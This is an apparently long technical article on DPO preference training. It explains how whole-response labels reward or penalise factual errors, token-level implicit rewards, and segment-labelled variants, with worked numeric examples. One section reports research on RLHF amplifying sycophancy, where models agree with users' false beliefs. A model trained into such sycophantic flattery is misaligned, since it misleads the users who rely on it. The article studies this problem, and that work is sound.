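*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports an experiment in which three annotators compared pairs of long factual answers. One answer in each pair contained one to three planted errors, such as a wrong name, number or date. The annotators called 18% of the comparisons a tie. In the rest, they preferred the answer without planted errors 77% of the time on average. In the other 23%, the label would have rewarded the answer with the errors.

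An error that occurs in only one pair therefore has about a 23% chance of being in the chosen response. If the same error occurs in three pairs and the judgements are independent, there is a 14% chance that most of the labels favour the response with the error. With eleven pairs, the chance falls to 2%. Whole-response labels are thus fairly reliable for identifying common errors but not rare ones.

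These figures may make ordinary preference data look better than it is, because answers in that data also differ in length, tone and completeness. Whether a label reflects an error also depends on what the labeller knows. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that two users picked the option with the most mistakes, while another, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up.

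### Equal weight for every token

The claim about the loss is a matter of algebra. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and as Gu and colleagues point out, one can group this sum by sentence:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_{i} \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\,|\,x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\,|\,x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}$$

Here $s_i$ is the *i*-th sentence of the response. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a sentence is true.

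Suppose the Danube answer from the first section, with its false sentence about the Adriatic, is the chosen response in a pair. The rejected response is plainer:

> The Danube starts in Germany. It passes through ten countries. It ends in the Black Sea. It is the longest river in Europe.

This answer names the right sea, but its last sentence is false because the Volga is longer. A judge who likes detail and doesn't check the geography might well prefer the other answer.

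At the start of training the margin is zero, so the strength factor σ(−margin) is 0.5. With β = 0.1, the update multiplies the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05, and that of every token in the rejected response by −0.05. In the chosen response, "Adriatic" therefore gets the same +0.05 as "Black Forest", and in the rejected response, "Black Sea" gets the same −0.05 as "longest".

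Suppose the probabilities of the sentences have later changed as follows. The log-ratios are invented, and the last column converts them into changes in probability.

| Response | Sentence | True? | Log-ratio | Probability relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Rises in the Black Forest | yes | +4 | 55 times higher |
| Chosen | Flows through four capitals | yes | +3 | 20 times higher |
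| Chosen | Empties into the Adriatic | no | +8 | about 3,000 times higher |
| Chosen | Second-longest river in Europe | yes | +5 | 150 times higher |
| Rejected | Starts in Germany | yes | −6 | 400 times lower |
| Rejected | Passes through ten countries | yes | −5 | 150 times lower |
| Rejected | Ends in the Black Sea | yes | −7 | 1,100 times lower |
| Rejected | Longest river in Europe | no | −2 | 7 times lower |

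The chosen log-ratios add up to 20 and the rejected ones to −20, so the margin is 0.1 × 40 = 4. The loss is then about 0.018, and each token's coefficient has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.0018. Training on this pair has nearly stopped, but it has already made the model far more likely to generate the false claim that the Danube flows into the Adriatic. Increases of this size are possible because any exact wording of a sentence starts out improbable.

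The loss would be the same if the chosen sentences had log-ratios of +10, +8, −8 and +10, which also add up to 20, but the false sentence would then be 3,000 times *less* likely than before. The DPO loss for one pair depends only on the totals, so if those are unchanged, the loss is the same whether the false sentence becomes more or less likely.

The best objection to this step is that equal coefficients needn't produce equal changes. A token's probability can barely rise if it is already 99%, and all tokens share the same parameters, so an update that changes one token's probability also changes others. The next section examines whether these effects direct more of the change to the faulty tokens.

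### From one pair to a dataset

The same error can turn up on either side of different pairs, and then the pushes partly cancel. A simplified calculation shows when. Suppose an error occurs at most once per response, in a share *c* of the chosen responses and a share *r* of the rejected ones. At the start of training, all margins are zero and every pair has the same strength factor. Over *N* pairs with β = 0.1, the coefficients on the error add up to

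$$0.05\,N\,(c - r)$$

For 1,000 pairs this gives:

| Error in chosen | Error in rejected | Upward push | Downward push | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| 40% | 40% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 45% | 35% | 22.5 | 17.5 | +5 |

In the first row, nearly a third of the chosen responses contain the error, but DPO still makes it less likely. The effect depends on whether the error is more common among the chosen responses or the rejected ones. Pairs in which both responses contain the error don't contribute to this effect.

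The calculation assumes that the error recurs in comparable contexts, so that a training update on one occurrence also affects the others. This is plausible for a common misconception, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It is less plausible for made-up book titles, which differ each time, unless the model has a general tendency to invent titles that training can weaken.

The audits of chosen responses therefore need to be compared with the error rate among rejected responses, which Góral and colleagues did not report. For mathematics labelled by final answer, that rate is easier to guess, because a solution that ends in a wrong answer nearly always contains a wrong step. Errors in general are then more common among the rejected solutions, even if half of the chosen ones are flawed. A particular bad habit may still go unpenalised. One flaw in Guo and colleagues' data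 is guessing a general rule from a few examples. This can lead to the right answer, so it might be as common among the chosen solutions as among the rejected ones.

### Experiments that vary the difference

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the frequency condition, though with a feature of style instead of an error. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response, and they trained it on responses with a fixed number of headings.

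| Training | Headings in chosen | Headings in rejected | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning pulled the model towards the three headings in its examples. DPO with the same examples as the chosen responses hardly changed the number of headings when the rejected responses also had three. When the rejected responses had two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The number of headings moved in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, as the calculation predicts. The size of the change is a warning, because the responses in each pair differed by only one heading.

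The same paper has the strongest evidence against the worry about faulty chosen responses. Geng and colleagues filtered a public dataset to keep only pairs whose chosen response came from a weaker model than the one being trained. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average benchmark score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. Imitating the chosen responses therefore harmed the model, but using them in comparisons did no harm on average. This average can hide particular errors that became more common.

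*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test for factual errors. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini mark each response in a set of preference pairs as factual or not. With the original labels, ordinary DPO made five of seven models less factual. Qwen2-7B's *hallucination rate*, the share of its answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for accuracy, rose from 18.2% to 23.8%. The researchers then swapped the labels in every pair where only the chosen response contained errors, and trained with the ordinary DPO loss again. With the swapped labels, Qwen2-7B's rate was 17.6%, and the other four models tested this way also had lower rates than with the original labels.

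Swapping labels does not show the model which sentence is wrong. It only makes errors rarer in the chosen responses, and that was enough to make the model produce fewer of them. The same model marked the training data and graded the results, which is a weakness of the experiment. The frequency condition also doesn't explain why ordinary DPO *lowered* the hallucination rate of the remaining two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, which had trained on the same kind of data. Both started above 40%, far higher than most of the others, so they may have had more to gain from any training on better answers.

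Gu and colleagues' results also fit the condition. They formed pairs by choosing the response with the highest share of correct sentences and rejecting the one with the lowest, so errors were rarer in the chosen responses. Plain DPO on these pairs raised the share of correct sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers from 49% to 68%, although many of the chosen responses presumably still contained errors. Leaving the misleading sentences out of the loss raised it further, to 78%, so the whole-response labels had helped but had not used all the information in the pairs.

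### Four ways for an error to survive

"Unpenalised" can describe four different situations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The error may be only in the chosen response, like the 3.16 given for the square root of 9. Training on this pair rewards the error. If the label was a mistake, other pairs with the same error will usually outweigh this one, and more data helps. One can also swap the label, as Chaduvula and colleagues did, but this penalises everything good about the formerly chosen response.

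If both responses contain the error, the pushes on it roughly cancel. They cancel exactly if the two responses are identical up to and including the error, because the same log-probability then gets +0.05 and −0.05. If the responses open differently, the two occurrences are not strictly comparable, a problem discussed further in the section on pairs that differ in one segment. Either way, more pairs of this kind won't correct the error, because none of them contains the right statement.

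Another pair from HH-RLHF shows why the definition of "the same error" matters. A user asked for *z* in the equation 23*z* + 3 = 10. The chosen response gave 0.7 and the rejected one 2.6, while the correct value is about 0.30. Because both responses got the algebra wrong, the pair provides little training signal about algebra in general, but it does push the model towards the specific claim that *z* is 0.7. Chaduvula and colleagues experimented with their own version of DPO, which gives extra weight to pairs where only the rejected response has errors. Leaving out all pairs with errors in both responses had no consistent effect on the hallucination rate, which rose in three models and fell in two.

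More data doesn't help if errors tend to accompany a trait that judges like. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of a judge who prefers a confident, elaborate answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra". If confident answers are wrong more often and judges like confidence, the chosen responses will repeatedly contain errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, the dataset from which Chaduvula and colleagues built their pairs, for stylistic biases and found the features it looked for more often in the chosen responses. This shows that preference data can favour traits other than accuracy, though not that errors accompanied those traits.

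Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the corresponding condition for training with a reward. Their starting point is the formula for the best policy, which DPO shares, so the result also describes what DPO would reach under ideal conditions. If a share *p* of the reference model's responses contains some error, the share under the best policy changes by

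$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_1 - m_0\big)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses with the error, $m_0$ is the average over responses without it, and $Z$ is the partition function. The error becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. With a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, this comes down to whether responses with the error have the higher average reward.

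In the earlier example with three possible answers, "The Adriatic Sea" had a reward of 0 and became rarer. Suppose judges like its confident wording so much that its reward is 2, the same as for the correct answer, "The Black Sea". At β = 1, its share then rises from 50% to 57%, although judges don't prefer it to the correct answer. Its share rises because its reward is above the average of the alternatives, which is lowered by "I don't know", with a reward of 1.

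Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), an error that the model almost never makes can hardly spread. Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to sycophancy, where the error is agreeing with a user's false belief. In their experiments, the learned reward favoured such agreement on some prompts, and this bias predicted whether training made the model more or less sycophantic. The rise in sycophantic agreement during Olmo 3's DPO stage may have a similar cause, if the strong model that wrote many of the chosen responses was also more agreeable than the weak one.

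Finally, the error may be in the rejected response, where DPO makes it less likely but stops too early. In the Danube pair, the false claim that it is the longest river in Europe had become only seven times less likely when the margin reached 4, because other sentences had supplied most of the margin. Any difference between the responses that is easy to learn can have this effect. In CantoneseLLM v2, the smaller model soon learned to tell the responses in most pairs apart by whether they contained reasoning, so later training steps could do little about any smaller faults in the rejected responses.

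The frequency calculation holds only while all pairs have the same strength factor, and easy pairs can even reverse its result. If the error occurs in 30% of chosen and 50% of rejected responses, and 10% of pairs have it on both sides, then out of 1,000 pairs, 200 have it only in the chosen response and 400 only in the rejected one. If the 400 have reached a margin of 2 because of some difference in format, their coefficient has dropped to 0.012, and together they push the error down by 4.8. If the 200 are still at a margin of zero, their coefficient is still 0.05 and together they push it up by 10, so the dataset now rewards an error that it penalised at first.

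So the argument holds for the direct push in a single pair, but it does not follow that an error goes unpenalised whenever chosen responses contain it. Over a dataset, the direct push fails to reduce an error if the error is at least as common in the chosen responses as in the rejected ones, with every pair weighted by its current strength factor. It also fails if these factors shrink to almost zero while the error is still likely.

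## Whether DPO finds the faulty tokens by itself

DPO weights every token in a response equally, but the updates partly cancel over many pairs, so tokens can still end up with different implicit rewards. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the original DPO paper, is the main theoretical reply to the objection to whole-response labels. It shows that an ideally trained DPO model has a separate implicit reward for each token, which measures how much that token changed the prospects of the whole response. If real models come close to this ideal, training on whole-response labels also assigns credit to individual tokens.

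### Each token as a decision

The original derivation of DPO treats a complete response as one choice, while the new one treats each token as a choice. Let *s* be the prompt and all the text so far, *a* the next token, and *s′* the text after adding that token. Each token may have its own reward $r(s,a)$, and the reward of a response is the sum over its tokens. If a judge scores only finished responses, every token except the last has a reward of zero.

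The *value* of a text, $V(s)$, is the highest average reward, net of the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve by continuing it. A finished response has a value of zero. Writing the token $a$ is therefore worth $r(s,a) + V(s')$, the token's own reward plus the value of the resulting text, $s'$.

This turns the choice of each token into a small copy of the problem that DPO solves for whole responses. The best policy again multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential factor and rescales them:

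$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\; e^{\,(r(s,a)+V(s'))/\beta}}{e^{\,V(s)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is the partition function for this one choice, which gives a formula for the value:

$$V(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\; e^{\,(r(s,a)+V(s'))/\beta}$$

One can compute it backwards from the ends of all possible responses, at least in principle. Taking logarithms of the best policy gives the central result:

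$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

A token's implicit reward equals its true reward plus the change in value. This sum is the token's advantage, which PPO estimates with its value model. An ideally trained DPO policy has these advantages built into its token probabilities.

Summing the formula over a whole response cancels all the intermediate values and leaves the response's total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt's value cancels in the margin. The result is the ordinary DPO loss, so the new derivation gives a meaning to the log-ratios of single tokens but requires no change to the training program.

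### Credit is not the same as correctness

Suppose a user asks which sea the Danube flows into and wants an answer of exactly two words. A judge gives "Black Sea" a reward of 2 and every other response 0. The reference model answers "Black Sea" 30% of the time, and β is 1. The value of the prompt is then $\ln(0.3\,e^2 + 0.7) = 1.07$.

In the response "The Adriatic Sea", the value drops to zero at "The", because the model can no longer give the required answer once it has written that word. "The" gets an implicit reward of −1.07, and "Adriatic" and "Sea" get zero. The best policy starts with "The" only about a third as often as the reference model, but after "The" it continues with "Adriatic" exactly as often as the reference model does. The whole penalty falls on the harmless article rather than the false word, because the article is the token that made failure inevitable.

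A mistake that the model can still repair is different. In the next example, a model calculates 17 × 6, and the judge gives 2 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The chances of success are invented, and represent how likely the reference model is to reach the correct answer from each point in the solution.

| Text so far ends with | Chance of a correct answer | Value | Implicit reward of this step |
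|---|---|---|---|
| (the question) | 80% | 1.81 | – |
| 10 × 6 = 60 | 90% | 1.91 | +0.10 |
| 7 × 6 = 48 | 5% | 0.28 | −1.63 |
| No, 7 × 6 = 42 | 95% | 1.96 | +1.68 |
| 60 + 42 = 102 | finished | 0 | +0.04 |

The slip receives −1.63 and the correction receives +1.63. If the model had instead continued with "60 + 48 = 108", that step would have received −0.28, even though the addition is correct, because it would have removed the last chance to recover from the slip.

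The penalty also depends on the reference model. If the model corrected such errors 70% of the time, the penalty for the same wrong equation would be only 0.21. That may suit someone who cares only about the final answer, but the implicit reward is the wrong quantity for someone who wants every false step marked as false, even when DPO has learned that reward perfectly.

### Moving credit without changing a preference

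Two scoring systems can assign the fault to different sentences and still give the same result for every pair of complete responses. For example, two versions of the Danube answer might share the sentence about the four capitals and differ in the next one.

| Scoring system | Next sentence | Score for the capitals | Score for the sea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empties into the Adriatic | 0 | −2 | −2 |
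| A | Empties into the Black Sea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Empties into the Adriatic | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | Empties into the Black Sea | −2 | +2 | 0 |

System A deducts points for the false sentence, while System B deducts them for the true sentence before it and restores them if the next sentence is right. Both systems give a response the same total, so no number of whole-response labels could show which system a judge had in mind.

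This is an example of *reward shaping*, which takes any function Φ of the text so far, sets it to zero at the end of a response, and adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each token's reward, where $s$ and $s'$ are the text before and after the token. Over a complete response, the additions sum to −Φ of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt. Earlier research on reinforcement learning had proved that such changes do not affect the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues added that they do not affect the preferences either, and that DPO can represent one member of each family of equivalent rewards, the one whose token rewards are advantages.

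So systems A and B lead to the same ideal DPO model with the same implicit rewards. Segment labels can record parts of a judge's opinion that whole-response labels cannot, but the ideal policy doesn't depend on those parts. They would change the ideal policy only if they also changed the totals, for instance by marking down a solution with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

### The altered summary

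The theory describes a model that fits the preferences perfectly. To see whether a real model behaves like this, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had told an interviewer they wanted a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and had been offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. They coloured each token by its implicit reward.

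The rewards for the altered tokens differed clearly between the two versions, while those for the other tokens stayed similar. The model also distinguished the second error, "management", from the tokens around it, even though the first error, "250k", had already spoiled the summary. A model that marked down everything after "250k" equally would not have done so.

The paper calls this evidence qualitative and calls for larger studies. It shows a few examples but doesn't count how often the lowest implicit reward falls on an error rather than a sound token. The errors were also inserted by hand, and one of them, a salary of 250,000, clashes with the post far more than the plausible mistakes a model makes on its own.

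A second experiment in the paper tests the token rewards indirectly. *Beam search* keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of just one. According to the theory, using it on a DPO model amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five partial summaries raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more made the summaries extremely long and lowered the win rate. The token probabilities evidently contain useful information about quality, but a wider search also finds summaries whose probabilities are too high for their quality.

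### A theorem about outcome labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, approached the question without looking at any trained model. They asked how much data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each attempt, compared with a learner that sees the reward of every step. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the observed totals. For any policy π, they bound the gap between its true average reward, $J(\pi)$, and the average that the fitted rewards predict, $\hat{J}(\pi)$:

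$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in each attempt, *n* the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions considered and δ the probability that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor. If attempts become four times as long, the bound grows eightfold, and returning it to its original value takes 64 times as many attempts.

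*C* measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the policy takes a step in a situation to how often that happens in the recorded data. If the policy takes a step that never occurs in the data, *C* is infinite and the bound is useless. Known guarantees for learning from step rewards depend on the same quantity. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

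Totals can be enough to compare individual steps, even though an overestimate at one step can hide an underestimate at another. Suppose a robot reaches a doorway by route A or B and leaves by route C or D. The totals are 5 for A then C, 3 for B then C, 4 for A then D, and 2 for B then D. So A is worth 2 more than B, and C is worth 1 more than D, although only whole trips were scored. One can still subtract a constant from the values of A and B and add it to those of C and D, as in reward shaping, but this doesn't change which route is best.

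The argument applies only when different histories can lead to the same situation. If the situation is the whole text so far, this never happens in text, so "empties into the Black Sea" after one opening counts as a different step from the same words after another. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level language models, coverage of steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. Covering whole responses can be much more demanding. Suppose there are 20 choices between two options, each option is chosen half the time in the data, and the policy always picks the first. Then *C* is 2 if situations don't include past choices, but 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, if they do. *C* doesn't account for the fact that a neural network may well treat similar contexts alike.

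Jia and colleagues extend the theorem to DPO. They assume that the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the best policy is among the candidates Π, and that the log-ratios stay within fixed limits. The DPO policy then falls short of the best one, on the KL-penalised objective, by at most about

$$H^{3/2}\,V_{\max}\,e^{2V_{\max}}\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *C* is the worst case over all candidate policies, and $V_{\max}$ is the range of total rewards. Widening this range from 1 to 4 multiplies the bound by about 1,600. The authors attribute the exponential factor to the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is much better than another, nearly every label favours the better one, so it takes a lot of data to learn how large the difference is.

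Because of the coverage problem, the DPO result is most useful in settings such as robotics and much weaker for ordinary text. It also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest possible loss, whereas in practice training makes one pass over a limited dataset in small steps. The result bounds the quality of the final policy but not the accuracy of the credit given to any one step, so a developer with 10,000 pairs can't infer from it that segment labels would be a waste of money.

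### Credit in trained models

The most favourable measurement comes from mathematics. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained models on whether complete solutions were right, using the log-ratio between two models as the reward, as in DPO. The resulting step rewards outperformed baseline methods on the MATH problems. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd brought no further improvement, but those labels come from final answers, so they may add little to the outcome labels. Labels from a person who checked the reasoning could still have helped.

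Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, report less favourable results for ordinary DPO. They plotted the implicit reward of each token in answers to a question about which number comes first when 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 are arranged in descending order. DPO had given almost the same reward to every token, though it gave lower rewards to a few wrong ones, such as "13" in the rejected response. This is a single pair, just as the salary example was a single post, and the two examples support different conclusions.

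The paper's own method, DPO-BMC, changes both the data and the loss. GPT-4 first edits the rejected response into a good one, using the original chosen response as a guide, so that the new pair differs mainly where the rejected response was at fault. The loss then gives each token that differs between the two a weight of 1 + 1/*p*, where *p* is the token's probability, and gives all other tokens a weight of 1. The 1/*p* term is capped at about 3 in the best setting. A differing token with a probability of 0.5 therefore counts three times as much as a shared one.

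On held-out pairs, DPO-BMC had an average margin of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for DPO. The larger margin doesn't show that DPO-BMC located errors better, because margins also grow if training simply moves the model further from the reference. The share of pairs ranked correctly is more informative, and it differed by only 1.4 percentage points (73.6% for DPO-BMC and 72.2% for DPO).

An experiment that separates the two changes gives better evidence on whether DPO needs to be shown where the responses differ. The first two columns give the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. The third gives the win rate, corrected for length, of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions.

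| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| DPO with token weights | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO on edited pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| DPO-BMC (both) | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

If DPO already concentrated on the decisive tokens, giving them extra weight should have made little difference. On the edited pairs, where the differing tokens are mostly real corrections, the extra weight added 1.7, 0.5 and 1.8 points. DPO evidently had room to improve, though not much in mathematics. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version of DPO in which another language model rated how much each token helped or harmed the response. This version scored 61.5, 48.2 and 17.2, barely different from ordinary DPO on the first two tasks. Either the token ratings were poor, or DPO's results were not limited by a failure to locate the errors.

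DPO can also give credit to the wrong token. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained ten models to translate questions into SQL, a database query language. DPO on pairs that contained only the finished queries made six of the models less accurate. In one faulty query, the model gave an exceptionally high implicit reward to a wrong token that had never appeared in the training data. For one Qwen model, the share of queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. The implicit reward that this model gave to its own queries kept rising after their accuracy began to fall.

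When the researchers added written reasoning before each query, DPO improved all ten models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. The labels still covered whole responses and depended only on whether the final query returned the right result. Coarse labels therefore don't always lead to poor credit assignment, and the form of the responses can matter as much as the coarseness of the labels.

The credit DPO assigns to each token can change even within one training run. *Se-DPO* (2026) found limited overlap between the 20% of tokens with the largest implicit rewards at earlier stages of training and the top 20% at the end.

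### The cost of learning a value function

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, point out a drawback of the token-level result. A separate reward model only has to learn the reward, but a DPO policy also has to learn the value function, which depends on everything the reference model might write next. The terms that give each token its credit therefore also make DPO's task harder.

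They illustrate this with a task in which a model writes just two tokens. A list of *d* numbers, called features, describes the first token, but its reward depends on only *k* of them. A reward learner that looks for simple explanations can exploit this. The DPO policy can't, because the value of the first token also depends on which second tokens are likely to follow it, and this can involve all *d* features. With *n* preference pairs, the squared error of the learned reward differences is at most of the order of

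$$\sqrt{\frac{k \ln d}{n}}$$

for the reward learner, up to minor factors, and at least of the order of *d*/*n* for DPO.

The two limits shrink at different rates as pairs are added, so the proven gap exists only while data are scarce. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, and 10,000 pairs, the reward learner's upper limit is about 0.1 and DPO's lower limit is about 1, ignoring constants. Beyond roughly a million pairs, DPO's lower limit drops below the reward learner's upper limit, and the theorem no longer proves a gap. Many DPO runs use tens of thousands of pairs, but nobody knows how many "features" a real preference has.

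Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters). They trained it on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for quality or safety, either with DPO or as a separate reward model. The reward model ranked responses better when data were scarce. In other experiments with the same model, DPO produced the better policy when the reward model was too weak, and RLHF did when they froze half of the policy's layers. The theory suggests that a small set of whole-response labels may not be enough for a DPO model to learn to assign credit to tokens well, but it doesn't make RLHF the better method in general.

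### Credit for wording instead of meaning

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, object that Shi and colleagues tailored their reward learner to the particular reward in the example. They trace the gap to the way DPO stores what it learns. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal state, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens. Making one token more likely takes probability away from the alternatives, including tokens that would have expressed the same idea. Training can therefore raise a chosen response while lowering a paraphrase of it. (It can even lower the chosen response itself, which a later section explains.)

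In their clearest test, the researchers used prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses as the chosen ones and four disagreeing responses as the rejected ones, and trained four small models on them. Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the separate reward models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit rewards were right for only 2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training had therefore taught the models to prefer disagreement when the responses were reworded.

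With ordinary datasets and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the effect was less extreme and sometimes reversed:

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
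| RewardMATH | other mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse when familiar subjects were worded in new ways, but better when a model trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain why it did better there.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* explains weak implicit rewards differently, arguing that DPO learns to generate good answers, which is harder than telling good answers from bad ones. Razin and colleagues tested this idea with a puzzle that requires finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A one-billion-parameter model trained with the DPO loss ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but couldn't produce a single correct route, so the difficulty of generating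 answers can't be the whole explanation. Both papers still attribute part of the problem to working through token probabilities.

These accuracies are for whole responses, so they are only indirect evidence about single faults. But the same mechanism would apply to a false claim. Training could make "It empties into the Adriatic Sea" less likely while leaving the paraphrase "Its mouth lies on the Adriatic coast" just as likely as before, or even more likely. Labelling the first sentence as a faulty segment wouldn't fix this if the loss still acts on the probabilities of that sentence's particular tokens.

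## Masking or weighting segments that have been labelled

The token rewards that DPO learns from whole-response labels only sometimes identify the faulty tokens, so several groups of researchers have added information about where the faults are. People or another model judge each segment, and a modified loss treats good and bad segments differently. These methods try to preserve DPO's main advantage, that it needs no separate reward model, though whether they succeed depends on what counts as a reward model.

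### Three meanings of "without an extra reward model"

A method does without a reward model in the weakest sense when none runs while the policy trains, even if somebody trained a scorer beforehand to produce the labels. Mask-DPO, for example, takes its labels from ANAH-v2, a model trained to find false sentences. Its training program loads only the policy and the reference model, as in ordinary DPO, but the method still depends on another network to judge responses, as a reward model would. Gu and colleagues call ANAH-v2 a reward model in places.

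In a stronger sense, nobody trains a scorer. Instead, human annotators label the segments, or a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 does so by following written instructions. Human labels cover only the responses people have read, whereas a trained scorer can label new responses whenever the policy changes.

The methods below all use segment labels. A later section covers the approach that uses only whole-response labels, in which the training program calculates token weights from quantities the models already compute.

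### A separate scorer for each kind of error

These methods try to avoid the approach of Fine-Grained RLHF, which Wu, Hu and colleagues described in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). The researchers had people mark errors in the answers that T5-large, a small language model, gave to questions with background passages. They used these labels to train three reward models, one for the relevance of each clause, one for the accuracy of each sentence, and one for the completeness of the whole answer.

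PPO then trains the language model on all three scores, applying each at the last token of the segment it rates. The reward is +0.5 for an accurate sentence and −0.5 for an inaccurate one, and +0.3 for a relevant clause and −0.3 for an irrelevant one. A false sentence therefore lowers the reward as soon as it ends, not only at the end of the answer.

Annotators compared answers from Fine-Grained RLHF and ordinary RLHF on 200 test questions. They preferred Fine-Grained RLHF's answer on 61 questions (30.5%) and ordinary RLHF's on 49 (24.5%), and rated the rest as ties. That gap could easily arise by chance. On completeness alone, Fine-Grained RLHF won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

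The three scorers also balanced one another. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance scorer, answers became about three-quarters longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the accuracy scorer, answers became nearly a quarter shorter and contained many false statements. Methods that label only one kind of error have no other scorer to offset such side effects.

A second experiment isolates the effect of scoring each sentence. GPT-2 continued texts that tend to provoke toxic language, and Perspective, an existing classifier, measured the toxicity. Ordinary RLHF used one score for the whole continuation. Fine-Grained RLHF rewarded each sentence according to how much it changed the score. The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one. Averaged across prompts, this fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score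 and to 0.081 with the sentence scores.

The sentence rewards in this experiment add up to the toxicity of an empty text minus that of the full text. Apart from a constant, this equals the single score, so by the earlier argument about reward shaping, both versions have the same ideal policy. The sentence scores contained no new judgement about which continuation was better, but they made it easier for PPO to learn from limited training. This is good evidence that knowing where a fault is can help even when it changes no preference between whole responses, though the same classifier supplied the rewards and graded the results.

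### Labelled spans without pairs

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, built segment labels into DPO itself. Ten annotators marked spans in 16,000 image descriptions generated by the model InstructBLIP as accurate, inaccurate, "analysis" or "unsure". "Analysis" means subjective interpretation, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life.

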